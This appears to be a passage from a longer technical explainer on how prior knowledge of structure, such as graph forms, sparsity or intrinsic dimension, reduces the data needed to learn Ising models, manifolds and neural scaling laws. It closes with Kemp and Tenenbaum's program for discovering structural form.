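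Beretta, Battistin and colleagues (2017), in *The Stochastic complexity of spin models*, give a fuller formula than the half-log rule, in which a model with k parameters adds (k/2)log(N/2π) plus a constant to the description length. The constant depends on how the parameters constrain one another. If they don't, it is k·log π, and at N = 10,000 each parameter adds 6.97 bits instead of 6.64. In general, the constant depends on how the interactions are arranged, not on how many variables each involves. Beretta and colleagues found that models whose interactions stay within small separate groups are simple by this measure, while models that link every pair of variables are complex, even though statisticians often choose them for their simplicity. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* interprets the total added length as the logarithm of the number of distributions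 in the model that one could tell apart using the data, which directly extends the idea of counting hypotheses.

This number of bits is also how many more the learner needs to record the data than if it had been given the best-fitting parameters. Over 10,000 samples, the extra bits average 1.4 per sample for the unrestricted model and 0.13 for the known grid. The unrestricted learner needs about 139,000 samples, roughly fourteen times as many, to bring its average down to 0.13.

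A learner that knows only that there are 128 links needs 683 bits to identify them and about 1,280 for the same 192 parameters, or roughly 1,960 in all. This is much closer to the total for the known grid than to the 13,800 bits of the unrestricted model.

### Does the parameter count explain why neural networks work?

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, criticise Lin and colleagues from the perspective of philosophy of science. They agree that the success of neural networks depends on facts about the world, but doubt that networks learn the kind of simple functions physicists like. To tell cats from dogs, they argue, a network must detect correlations among many pixels at once, and functions that do this are likely to be complicated. Even if networks did learn simple functions in physics, the relevance of those functions to recognising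 a dog would still need explaining. They think the main question is how training finds the functions that work.

Complicated correlations can come from a simple set of links, which weakens the point about correlations. In an Ising model on a grid, distant nodes have no direct link but are still correlated through the chains of nodes between them. At a critical link strength, these correlations extend across the whole grid and fall off only as a power of distance. Three parameters are enough to produce this. So we can't use the complexity of the correlations in a set of images to work out how many parameters the process behind them has.

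The gap between physics and photographs is a more serious problem, and Lin and colleagues acknowledged much of it. They wrote that if we discard some of the variables in a simple system, or observe them only through some generic transformation, the result will usually be complicated, and that whether locality applies has to be judged case by case. A photograph of a dog is a hard case because the dog's posture, the lighting and anything in front of the dog are all hidden variables. The count of three parameters suits a magnet or a steady sound much better than a photograph.

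Batterman and Woodward prefer evidence from the images themselves. They cite measurements showing that collections as different as handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and photographs of animals share a power-law pattern in the correlations between pixels. Uncorrelated random data lack this pattern. This is better evidence about images than an analogy with physics, but it doesn't give a number of bits.

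The critics are right to ask how training finds the right function, but Lin and colleagues addressed only what a network can express and how many parameters it needs. They treated how quickly it can learn those parameters as a separate question. Even if a system has a local, repeating structure, a learner that doesn't know this starts with all 2,080 parameters. The criticism therefore limits what the parameter count can explain about deep learning, but the arithmetic still holds for a learner that has been told about the grid.

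### From bits to samples

In the game of sixty-three, each answer carried one bit, so six bits took six questions. By the same reasoning, the number of samples must be at least about the number of bits needed to identify the answer divided by the number of bits one sample provides. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, makes this limit precise. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe it as perhaps the most versatile tool for proving that no algorithm can succeed with too little data.

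Suppose the true graph is equally likely to be any of M candidates, and a learner guesses it from n independent samples. Let I be the mutual information between the graph and one sample, which is the average number of bits by which seeing the sample reduces uncertainty about the graph. Then the probability of a wrong guess satisfies

P(error) ≥ 1 − (nI + 1)/log₂M.

To see why, imagine a referee who knows the true graph and has to correct the learner's guess. The referee first says whether the guess is right, which takes at most one bit. If it is wrong, naming the true graph takes at most log₂M bits more. So the uncertainty left after the guess is at most 1 + P(error) × log₂M. The learner began with log₂M bits of uncertainty, and n samples can't have removed more than nI of them, however cleverly the learner used them. Putting the two statements together gives the inequality. For an error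 probability of at most δ, it becomes

n ≥ ((1 − δ)log₂M − 1)/I.

One sample of 64 two-valued variables can reveal at most 64 bits. So with δ = 0.05, identifying an arbitrary graph takes at least 30 samples. The minimum falls to 11 if the number of links is known, 9 if every node is known to have four neighbours, and 5 if the graph is known to be a grid but the positions of the nodes are unknown.

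No learner could succeed with so few samples. Shanmugam, Tandon and colleagues (2014), in *On the Information Theoretic Limits of Learning Ising Models*, point out that this kind of lower bound is very loose because it ignores the strength of the links. A sample could provide 64 bits about the graph only if the graph determined all 64 values exactly. In an Ising model, the values are largely random, so most of the 64 bits are noise.

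In the simplest case, there is only one link, with strength 0.2 and no leanings, and the learner has to find which of the 2,016 pairs of nodes it joins. Identifying the pair takes 11 bits, but the linked nodes agree in only 60% of samples, compared with 50% for any other pair. Scarlett and Cevher show that for a single link of strength λ, one sample provides at most 1.44 λ·tanh λ bits. At λ = 0.2 this is 0.057 bits, so the learner needs at least 166 samples.

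If every link in the grid has strength 0.2, the same method gives an upper limit of about 4 bits per sample for the whole grid. The minimum number of samples needed to identify the grid when positions are unknown therefore rises from 5 to about 67.

### Forests

Theorems about Ising models show how the need for data grows with the number of nodes p. The simplest concern forests, which are graphs without cycles. Scarlett and Cevher's guide proves that if all links have the same strength λ, then for large p any learner that recovers every forest with error probability at most δ needs at least about

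(1 − δ) × max{log₂p, 2 ln p/(λ·tanh λ)}

samples. The first term comes from counting. There are p^(p−2) trees (forests in one piece) on p nodes, so identifying one takes (p − 2)log₂p bits, and each sample reveals at most p. The second term comes from the problem of finding a single link.

At a fixed link strength λ, the limit grows as log p. When links are weak, tanh λ is close to λ, so the limit grows as log p divided by λ². Halving the strength of weak links therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. These limits are tight up to a constant factor as long as λ stays bounded. In 1968, C. Chow and C. Liu had already found a fast method for trees, which measures how strongly the two nodes in each pair depend on each other and picks the tree whose links have the largest total dependence.

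Two nodes joined by a weak link have a correlation of about λ, while chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√n between unlinked nodes in n samples. The real correlation stands out only when n is well above 1/λ², which explains that factor in the growth rate. The log p factor arises because there are about p²/2 pairs, any of which might look linked by chance. For each pair, the probability of this error falls exponentially with n, so by the union bound a number of samples proportional to log p is enough to guard against all such errors. The same logarithm appeared when a learner had to reject every bad hypothesis at once.

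### Graphs with few links per node

Real networks usually have cycles, so a more useful restriction is that no node has more than d neighbours. For a fixed d, with known strengths that stay bounded, Santhanam and Wainwright proved that the number of samples needed grows as log p/λ² when links are weak. They showed both that fewer samples fail and that a constant multiple of this number is enough. If d grows along with the graph, and the links weaken in proportion to 1/d, any method needs at least

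c₁ · max{d², 1/λ²} · log p

samples, and some method succeeds with

c₂ · max{d², 1/λ²} · d · log p,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The two differ by a factor of d. When the learner doesn't know the strengths, their guarantee for fixed d is weaker and grows as log p/λ⁴, although they suspected that a more careful proof would improve it.

The condition that links weaken as d grows is needed because several strong links can hide one another, even though a single strong link is easy to find. Santhanam and Wainwright give the example of three nodes with two equally strong links. If the links are extremely strong, all three nodes nearly always agree, whichever pair has no link. At a strength of 3, all three agree in 99.5% of samples, and only the remaining 0.5% help identify the missing link. In general, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the total strength of the links at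 a node.

These results describe growth rates, and the constants can be very large. For 64 nodes with at most four links each, known link strengths of 0.2 and a 95% chance of success, their sufficient condition gives about 333,000 samples. The lower limit from the single-link problem, which also applies to this class of graphs, is 166, so the true number lies between the two. The formula is more informative about growth, since going from 64 nodes to 1,024 raises the sufficient number by less than half.

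The method behind that guarantee compares candidate graphs by brute force, which is practical only for small graphs. According to *Estimating Ising Models in Total Variation Distance* (2025), Guy Bresler published the first polynomial-time algorithm for arbitrary graphs of bounded degree in 2015, but it needed a number of samples doubly exponential in d. A 2017 algorithm needed only about e^d·log p samples, which matches the growth of Santhanam and Wainwright's lower limit. A learner can therefore recover these graphs with a feasible amount of computation from a number of samples that grows only logarithmically with p.

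*Learning Gaussian DAG Models without Condition Number Bounds* (2025) uses Fano's inequality to prove a lower limit on the data needed to learn a directed graph in which no path leads back to its start. The limit grows as the logarithm of the number of nodes, as it does for two-valued variables, though the variables here are continuous.

### Fewer bits do not always mean fewer samples

Knowing more about a graph's form doesn't always reduce the data needed to identify it in the worst case. Shanmugam and colleagues considered graphs in which every node has either d or d − 1 neighbours, a much smaller class than the graphs in which every node has at most d. When connection strengths are low enough to avoid exponential growth, the lower limit on the data needed still grows as d²·log p for the smaller class, just as it does for the larger one.

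This is because the hardest part of the problem is telling apart graphs that produce nearly the same data, such as two that differ by a single link inside a tightly connected group, and the smaller class still contains many such graphs. Fano's inequality depends on both the number of candidates and the information per sample. A restriction that removes only the easily distinguished candidates reduces their number without making the rest any easier to tell apart. So the drop from 683 to 541 bits in the table of graphs above, though it reflects fewer possible graphs, may not reduce the number of samples needed at all.

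Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *On the Difficulty of Selecting Ising Models with Approximate Recovery*, found that in many cases these lower limits keep the same growth rate, or lose only a logarithmic factor, even when the learner may get up to about a quarter of the links wrong. The clearest exception is when nearly every node has the maximum of d links, as in a grid. There the limit they could prove for approximate recovery was much lower than the one for exact recovery, and they left open whether the problem is easier or their proof is too weak.

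### What the grid adds to sparsity

These theorems assume only that links are few, not that they form a lattice. That is enough for the number of samples needed to grow logarithmically with the number of nodes, p, provided the links are neither too weak nor too strong. Without knowing that links are few, even the crude lower bound on samples grows in proportion to p, because there are about p²/2 bits to learn and each sample contains at most p bits. At 1,024 nodes, this bound is 486 samples for an arbitrary graph and 18 for a graph with two links per node.

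In practice, sparsity is often a safer assumption than a lattice. In many of the systems that Nguyen and colleagues review, including neurons, genes and proteins, the links don't follow any regular lattice, so a learner restricted to lattices couldn't find the true network. Knowing more about the model can also change what kind of data a learner needs. *Computationally sufficient statistics for Ising models* (2026) shows that a learner can work from summary statistics alone, such as how often certain groups of nodes agree, and suggests that stronger assumptions could let it use smaller groups.

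If the connections form a lattice that the learner already knows, it needs samples only to estimate the strengths of the links, not to find them. If the lattice also repeats, with the same strengths everywhere, each sample provides one observation of a strength for every copy of that link. When the strengths are moderate, so that distant parts of the grid are nearly independent, a 32-by-32 grid provides about sixteen times as much information per sample about its three parameters as an 8-by-8 grid does. The learner therefore needs fewer samples as a repeating lattice grows, whereas it would need more, even if only logarithmically, if it had to find the links.

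## How does the number of dimensions change the data needed?

A learner designed for data from a two-dimensional grid has the number of dimensions built in, along with other information about the data. Most learning problems don't come with that number. Each measured quantity adds a dimension, so an input with ten measurements is a point in ten-dimensional space. The amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem called the curse of dimensionality.

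### Counting cells

Suppose we divide each axis into ten steps. One dimension then has ten cells, two have a hundred, and ten have ten billion. If a function assigns yes or no to each cell, and the values are independent of one another, specifying the function takes one bit per cell, which is ten bits in one dimension and ten billion bits in ten dimensions.

Real functions are usually smoother than this, so nearby points tell us something about each other. Statisticians measure smoothness by a number s. With s = 1, the function's slope has a limit. With s = 2, there is also a limit on how quickly the slope changes, and so on. In the worst case, the squared error of the best method falls with the number of noisy examples, n, as

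n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

where d is the number of dimensions. Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, note that neural networks are subject to the same rate unless the function has some further structure, such as being built from functions of fewer variables.

For s = 1 and a target squared error of 0.01, the formula gives n = 10^(d+2) if we ignore constants. We can get the same answer from the cells. A squared error of 0.01 is a typical error of 0.1. If the slope is at most 1, the function changes by about 0.1 across a cell of width 0.1, so we only need to learn one number for each of the 10^d cells. If the noise in each label has variance 1, averaging 100 labels per cell reduces the variance to 0.01, so we need 100 × 10^d = 10^(d+2) examples in total.

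| Dimensions | Cells | Examples, s = 1 | Examples, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | about 320 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10 million | about 32,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1 million million | 10 million |

Extra smoothness can make up for extra dimensions, because the rate depends only on the ratio d/s. A function of ten variables with s = 5 needs about 10,000 examples, the same as a function of two variables with s = 1. Kpotufe (2011) proved in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* that for s = 1 no method beats this rate in the worst case, however the inputs are distributed, as long as the share of them within a distance r of any point grows as r^d.

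### Dimensions that matter and dimensions that don't

That last condition refers to how the data vary, not to how many quantities we measure. If we photograph a vase as it turns on a turntable, each photograph has thousands of pixel values, but only the angle changes, so the photographs lie along a closed curve in pixel space. Their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which they vary, is one. (If the right answer doesn't depend on the angle, that symmetry removes this dimension too.) A curve like this is a one-dimensional manifold, a smooth surface is a two-dimensional one, and manifolds can have any number of dimensions.

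Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2018), in *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, worked out how much data it takes to find the manifold itself. They measured error by the largest gap between the estimated and true manifolds, and assumed bounded noise perpendicular to the manifold. With n data points, the best possible error then falls as n^(−2/(2+d)), up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the manifold's own dimension. The number of measured quantities, D, doesn't affect the rate. Ignoring constants, finding a curve to within 0.01 takes about 1,000 points whether the curve lies in 3 dimensions or 3,000.

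Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tested whether neural networks benefit in the same way. They used an image generator whose pictures depend on 128 adjustable numbers, and fixed some of them to control the intrinsic dimension. Networks learning to tell two breeds of dog apart needed more pictures when all 128 numbers could vary than when only 16 could. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across, which adds measured quantities but no new variation, hardly changed the number of pictures needed.

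Pope and colleagues also estimated the dimension of real image collections. ImageNet photographs have 150,528 pixel values each, but the estimates of their intrinsic dimension range from 26 to 43. This huge reduction isn't enough to explain how networks learn from photographs. With 26 dimensions and s = 1, the formula above still gives 10²⁸ examples, while networks often manage with a few thousand per class. The functions they learn must be much smoother than s = 1 implies, or have some other structure. Pope and colleagues likewise concluded that dimension matters on real images but isn't the only factor.

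### Can a learner find the dimension for itself?

The saving so far comes from the data actually having few dimensions, but the learner may also need to know this in advance. The estimator that achieves the rate for manifolds searches only among manifolds of dimension d, so it must be given d. Genovese and colleagues also gave a simpler estimator that doesn't use d, but its guaranteed error falls only as (log n/n)^(1/D). For a curve in ten dimensions, guaranteeing the same error takes about 10²⁰ points with the simpler estimator and 1,000 with the one that uses d.

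Picking one of ten possible dimensions takes only 3.3 bits, so a learner should be able to infer d from very little data. The large gap probably overstates how much data knowing d saves, because the simple estimator is crude and needs more data than necessary.

Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2016), in *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold*, confirmed that finding the dimension takes little data if the points lie exactly on a well-behaved manifold, because the chance of choosing the wrong dimension then falls faster than exponentially in the number of points, n. Their method finds the shortest path that visits every point. If the points lie on a curve, this path can't be longer than the curve, however many points there are. Random points on a surface are about 1/√n apart, so the shortest path through all n of them is about √n long and keeps growing as points are added. The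 learner therefore chooses "curve" if the path is shorter than some threshold and "surface" if it is longer. To compare higher dimensions, it raises the length of each step to the power of the lower dimension before adding the steps up.

With a high enough threshold, points on a curve always pass this test, so the test can only fail when points on a surface happen to have an unusually short path. The steps in such a path must average about 1/n in length. A random point lands that close to the previous one with probability about 1/n², so for n points in a given order the probability is about n^(−2n). There are fewer than n^n orders, so by the union bound the probability that any of them gives a short path is about n^(−n), times some constant to the power n. For 20 points, n^(−n) is about 10^(−26), although a large constant could make the probability much higher. Neighbouring high dimensions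 are harder to tell apart. For nine and ten dimensions, the factor n^(−n) becomes about n^(−n/9).

The proof needs several conditions:

- The manifold fits inside a box of known size.
- It has no sharp bends and doesn't nearly touch itself. The measure of this is its reach, the radius of the largest ball that can roll freely over it.
- The points don't pile up too densely in any one part of it.
- There is no noise. Kim and colleagues note that earlier work by Vladimir Koltchinskii, which allowed for noise, found an error that falls only exponentially.

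The problem has no solution without the condition on bends, because a curve can wind back and forth until it passes through any finite set of points in a square. The threshold also depends on constants that a real learner wouldn't know, and Kim and colleagues themselves doubted that the method would work well in practice.

### Methods that never ask for the dimension

Some learners benefit from low-dimensional data without estimating its dimension. Nearest-neighbour regression predicts the value at a new point by averaging the labels of the k closest examples. Noise in the labels contributes about 1/k to the squared error. Increasing k reduces this noise but brings in more distant examples whose true values differ, which adds about r², where r is the distance to the kth neighbour. If the n examples lie on a d-dimensional manifold, r scales as (k/n)^(1/d), however many quantities are measured.

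The two errors balance when k is about n^(2/(2+d)), so the best k depends on d. Kpotufe found a way to get close to this balance without working out d. The learner widens the neighbourhood until r² reaches θ/k, where θ is an allowance for noise that grows slowly with n. This works because the distances show how quickly the neighbourhood fills up. The squared error falls as n^(−2/(2+d)) up to logarithmic factors. The d in this rate is the dimension near the new point, so the error falls faster where the data has fewer dimensions.

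Kpotufe's guarantee holds without knowing d, but n examples count as only n/θ. With Gaussian noise and the suggested θ of about (ln n)², a million examples count as roughly 5,000. Little of this reduction comes from not knowing d, because the bound for a k chosen in advance has a similar factor. Not knowing d also means that the low-dimensional neighbourhood must contain more than about n^(−1/3) of the data, which is 1% for a million examples, again ignoring constants.

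Banerjee and Sarkar cite a 1997 proof by Oleg Lepski and Vladimir Spokoiny that any method that adapts to unknown smoothness at a single point must lose a logarithmic factor. Their own method loses this factor and adapts to both smoothness and dimension by training a small neural network on only the nearest neighbours of each new point. Another approach is to estimate the dimension first and then treat the estimate as the true dimension, as in *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* (2019) and *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025).

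Ordinary deep networks can also achieve the lower-dimensional rate, according to *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019), even when the data don't form a smooth manifold. But Banerjee and Sarkar point out that some proofs of this kind require choosing the set of networks with knowledge of the intrinsic dimension d, so those proofs don't show that a network adapts to d on its own.

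### Does dimension set the scaling exponents of neural networks?

If networks do adapt, the dimension of the data should show up in how fast they improve. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that it does. Researchers had found that a network's loss (its average error) falls as N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is the scaling exponent. Sharma and Kaplan suggested that a network with N parameters in effect cuts the data manifold into N pieces, each about N^(−1/d) across. Networks with the common ReLU activation fit a flat function to each piece. The error of a flat fit to a smooth curve grows as the square of the piece's width, so the squared error grows as the fourth power, which gives

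loss ∝ N^(−4/d), or α ≈ 4/d.

The same reasoning applies to the number of examples if the labels have no noise, since n examples are about n^(−1/d) apart. In either case the exponent is at least 4/d, and it can be larger if the target is simpler than a generic smooth function.

To test this, they trained networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. The dimension they measured inside the trained networks was close to 4/α throughout. In a stricter test, the target was a sum of two functions of three variables each. The measured dimension was about six, but the exponent matched a dimension of three, as they had predicted for a network that learns the two parts separately. The rule also fitted a small image classifier, but it fitted language models less well. Their exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, while the measured figure was above 90. This is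 consistent with the rule giving a lower limit on the exponent, but it leaves most of the exponent's value unexplained.

The best later evidence for the idea comes from particle physics, where the dimension is known exactly. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how likely different outcomes of a particle collision are. Each outgoing particle has three components of momentum, and conservation of energy and momentum removes four, so n outgoing particles give 3n − 4 dimensions. Across eleven processes, the exponents fell as the number of particles rose, and nearly all stayed above 4/d. The exceptions came from processes with only two outgoing particles, and the researchers suspect that sharp peaks in those functions violate the smoothness assumption.

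However, the limit was a poor guide to how much data the networks needed. For a process with eight dimensions, the limit is 0.5, but the measured exponent was 0.94. Bahl and colleagues predicted from two short training runs that the network would reach their target error with 17,000 examples, and it did. With an exponent of 0.5, they would have predicted 560,000.

For language, recent evidence favours explanations that don't involve a manifold. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data exponent from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^(−β). With P tokens of training text, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√P, so a model can learn to use context only up to a distance of about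 P^(1/(2β)). The second is how quickly uncertainty about the next token approaches its final level as the context length n grows, which they describe as n^(−γ). Combining the two gives an exponent of γ/(2β), with no free parameters. This matched the learning curves of small language models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

Scaling laws can also arise where there is no obvious manifold. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports them for networks trained on random walks over graphs, where the data are sequences of symbols. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that general mechanisms fix the exponents and that the data change only the coefficients. That can't be true of every task, since the exponents in the physics experiments changed with the dimension. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) still defends Sharma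 and Kaplan's argument as the reason language exponents are so small.

Estimating a dimension from an exponent is also unreliable. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the conversion 2/α instead of 4/α, which would give language 26 dimensions instead of 53, and warns that these estimates are rough because training and data coverage also affect the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan's argument works best as a lower limit for smooth functions of continuous variables, and it hasn't become a general explanation of why networks improve as they grow.

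### When it helps to be told

Knowing the dimension in advance can greatly reduce the data needed, but only when the dimension is hard to estimate from the data. This happens when there are few samples, when the noise is heavy or when the manifold is strongly curved.

Noise and small samples can distort the dimension estimates from TwoNN, a popular estimator that Sharma and Kaplan used. TwoNN compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. On a locally flat manifold of dimension d, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 2^(−d), which is a half on a curve, a quarter on a surface and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions, so d can be estimated from the spread of these ratios. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) describes a test with 500 points on spheres in a 32-dimensional space, with noise of 0.05 in every direction.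 The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, with an estimate of 18.7 for a circle, whose dimension is one.

If that circle has a radius of 1, neighbouring points along it are about 0.013 apart, but the noise alone separates two points by about 0.4. The nearest neighbours therefore reflect the noise, which fills all 32 dimensions. A learner that used 18.7 as d in the formula for k would average about 2 neighbours instead of the 63 it would use with the right dimension, and its predictions would contain about thirty times as much label noise. Knowing that d = 1 would help a great deal here. Kpotufe's rule is less prone to this mistake because it doesn't use an estimate of d.

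More data won't necessarily improve an estimate of intrinsic dimension when the data are noisy, because extra points bring the nearest neighbours closer together, which makes the noise larger relative to the distances between them. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, tested eight estimators on 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere. All eight estimates rose as the noise increased, and TwoNN, one of the best estimators without noise, was among the most sensitive to it. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) calls the problem partly ill-defined, because noisy data do occupy every dimension of the space.

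Using larger neighbourhoods reduces the effect of noise, but on a strongly curved manifold these neighbourhoods are no longer flat. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call this the noise-curvature dilemma. In their tests without noise, the amount of curvature mattered little by itself. Changing a sphere's radius from 0.01 to 100 barely changed the estimates, since it only rescales every distance. But on shapes whose curvature varied from place to place, the estimates got worse as that variation increased.

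Bends that are tight compared with the size of the manifold also increase the number of points needed. Kim and colleagues proved a lower limit which implies that halving the reach quadruples the number of points needed before the error can start to fall faster than exponentially. In three dimensions, halving a small reach multiplies the number of points required for their guarantee on the path method by 4,096.

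Even in these cases, knowing the dimension d may not be enough. Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2011), in *Manifold estimation and singular deconvolution under Hausdorff loss*, proved that with Gaussian noise in every direction, the worst-case error in locating a manifold can't fall faster than 1/log n, even for a learner that knows d. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the number of examples, for instance from a thousand to a million.

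Knowing the coordinates helps a learner much more than knowing only the number of dimensions. If someone photographs a vase on a turntable and records the angle with each photograph, the learner can ignore the pixels and work with one number. If it knows only that the photographs vary along one dimension, it still has to find the curve they lie on in pixel space.

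## Must the form be fixed, or can it be learned cheaply?

A designer who builds a grid into a learner assumes that the data come from a grid. A safer plan is to give the learner a short list of forms and have it use the data to choose among them. This requires very little extra data, which is the main objection to fixing the form in advance. For example, as already noted, a learner can work out the number of dimensions from a few points when there is little noise.

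### What a list of forms costs

Suppose the designer can think of k forms. For each form i there is a prior p_i, which spreads its probability over the structures of that form. The learner doesn't know which form is right, so it uses the average of the k priors:

p(h) = (1/k)(p₁(h) + p₂(h) + … + p_k(h)).

No term in this sum is negative, so p(h) is at least p_i(h)/k for every form i. Taking logarithms gives

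log₂(1/p(h)) ≤ log₂(1/p_i(h)) + log₂k.

With k candidate forms, the learner therefore needs at most log₂k more bits than if it had been told the right form. The proof requires no assumptions about the data. By the earlier formula for soft biases, the extra bits correspond to (ln k)/ε more examples. At an error of 10%, that is about 21 examples for eight forms and 69 for a thousand.

The same inequality applies to predictions. The average of k models assigns any dataset at least 1/k of the probability that the best model assigns it. Encoding the data with the average therefore takes at most log₂k more bits than with the best model, however many samples there are.

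For the network of 64 nodes, learning the form as well adds little to the data needed. As before, identifying a graph of known form takes 296 bits to place the nodes, minus a few bits for the symmetries of the pattern. That came to 287 bits for the 8-by-8 grid with joined edges. A ring has 128 symmetries, which leaves 289 bits. A 4-by-4-by-4 grid with joined faces has 46,080 symmetries, because it is the same graph as the corners and edges of a six-dimensional cube, and this leaves about 280 bits. Choosing among the three forms adds log₂3, or 1.6 bits. If every link in the grid has a strength of 0.2, one sample carries up to about 4 bits, so the choice of form adds less than half a sample to the minimum number needed.

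Letting the learner choose among three forms, instead of fixing one, therefore keeps nearly all of the saving over an arbitrary graph, which takes 2,016 bits to specify. If the learner also knew the positions under each form, it would need only the 1.6 bits that identify the form.

### What the list leaves out

A list of forms is a hard bias, so no amount of data can lead the learner to a form that isn't on it. As in the mushroom example, a cautious designer can avoid this by reserving a thousandth of the prior for all possible graphs. The learner then needs almost no extra bits for graphs of the listed forms. But for any other graph it needs about 10 bits more than the usual 2,016, so it does no better than a learner with no knowledge of form.

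A count of bits also doesn't measure computing time. Going from eight forms to sixteen adds one bit but doubles the work for a learner that fits each form separately. Fitting even one form can be hard. There are about 10⁸⁹ ways to place 64 nodes on a grid, too many to try, so practical programs improve a placement step by step and may stop at one that isn't the best.

### A program that chooses among eight forms

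Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum built a program that learns form from data, described in their 2008 article *The discovery of structural form*. The program takes a set of items, such as animals, and finds both the form that suits them best and the best structure of that form. Kemp's 2008 MIT doctoral thesis, *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, gives a fuller account.

The list has eight forms: partitions (separate groups), chains, orders, rings, hierarchies, trees, grids and cylinders. In an order, each item links to every item below it. In a tree, items appear only at the tips of the branches, while in a hierarchy they also appear at the branching points.

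Each of the first six forms has a simple rule, called a graph grammar, that generates it. The rule starts from a single node and repeatedly splits one node into two, specifying how the two new nodes connect to each other and to the old node's neighbours. In a chain, the new nodes link to each other, and each takes over one of the old node's two links. A ring grows the same way but starts from a node linked to itself. A grid is the product of two chains, and a cylinder is the product of a chain and a ring.

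For data D, the program looks for the structure S and form F with the highest value of

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) × P(S | F) × P(F).

The last factor, P(F), is the same for all eight forms, so specifying one takes log₂8 = 3 bits. The middle factor penalises complex structures. A node can hold several similar items, and each additional node divides the probability by e³, or about 20, which adds 4.3 bits.

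The probabilities of all structures of a given form must also add up to one, so a form with more possible structures assigns less probability to each. Every chain is a grid with one row, so the best grid always fits the data at least as well as the best chain, and a program that compared only fit would never prefer a chain. But there are more grids than chains, so a chain has a higher prior probability when treated as a chain than as a one-row grid.

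The first factor, P(D | S), measures fit. It is high when linked items have similar features. If f_i is the value of some feature at node i, the probability of the whole set of values is proportional to

exp(−¼ Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²),

where w_ij is zero for unlinked nodes and larger for shorter links. "Has wings" is a probable feature on a tree that puts the birds together, and an improbable one on a tree that scatters them.

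Kemp first tested the program on artificial data from five known structures, and it found the right form each time. On the chain-shaped data, though, the best chain was only about twice as probable as the best grid. The program then analysed real data:

- For 33 animals and 106 features, it chose a tree with branches for mammals, birds and insects. The tree was about 10 times as probable as the best hierarchy and 150 times as probable as the best chain.
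- For 13 US Supreme Court judges and their votes in 1,596 cases, it chose a chain from liberal to conservative.
- For people's judgements of how similar 14 colours look, it chose a ring, which is Newton's colour circle.
- For 16 computer-generated faces that varied in race and masculinity, it chose a grid with those two dimensions.

The program also handled data on who does what to whom, using a different formula for fit. It found an order in the dominance contests of a troop of monkeys, separate groups in the friendships of 67 prisoners, and a ring in the shell ornament trade among 20 New Guinea communities.

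Given the distances between 35 world cities, the program chose a cylinder because the right form, a sphere, wasn't on its list. The cylinder's chain roughly matched latitude and its ring roughly matched longitude. This is a reasonable map for most purposes, but no amount of additional distance data would have led the program to a sphere.

### How the chosen form changes with more data

Kemp also ran the program on the animal data as if the data had 5, 20 or 110 features, with the same pattern of similarities each time. The program selected a partition with 5 features, a simple tree with 20 and the full tree with 110.

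This is because each feature adds to the evidence for a structure, while the penalty for complexity stays the same. To offset its 4.3-bit penalty, an additional node must save nearly 0.9 bits per feature with 5 features, but only 0.04 bits with 110. More features therefore justify finer distinctions among the animals.

Kemp compares this shift to how children learn words. They first seem to sort objects into separate groups with one name each, and only later accept that a chihuahua is also a dog and an animal. The comparison is suggestive, but the simulation doesn't test whether children change their minds for the same reason.

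### A preference for few links instead of a list

The list itself may be unnecessary. All eight forms except the order have few links, so a general preference for few links might be enough to find them. This is the proposal of Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2018), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*. Their program considers every possible graph and gives structure S a prior proportional to

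exp(−β × number of links).

With their usual setting of β = 6, each additional link costs 8.7 bits. The measure of fit is similar to the earlier program's.

Lake and colleagues generated 1,000 features from each of several known structures and ran their search ten times on each. When each node held one item, the search recovered a ring and a grid exactly in all ten runs. It never recovered a chain exactly, because merging the last two items at each end saves a link and scores better than the true structure. In a second set of tests, where nodes could hold several items, the search recovered a tree every time, and also a ring of trees, which Kemp and Tenenbaum's list doesn't include.

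The two programs gave similar results on four of the same collections of real data.

| Data | Choosing from eight forms | Preferring few links |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Tree | Mostly a tree, with some links between branches |
| Judges | Chain | Nearly the same chain, with a few more links among conservatives |
| Colours | Ring | Ring |
| Faces | Grid | Two dimensions, but not a strict grid |

The links between branches of the animal tree place whales, dolphins and seals near the fish and the penguin, which share their habitat and body shape, while keeping them close to other mammals. A strict tree could not show both relationships. The preference for few links also worked on data with no obvious form, such as the votes of 98 US senators. The resulting graph separated the two parties, joined only by links between one moderate Democrat and two moderate Republicans.

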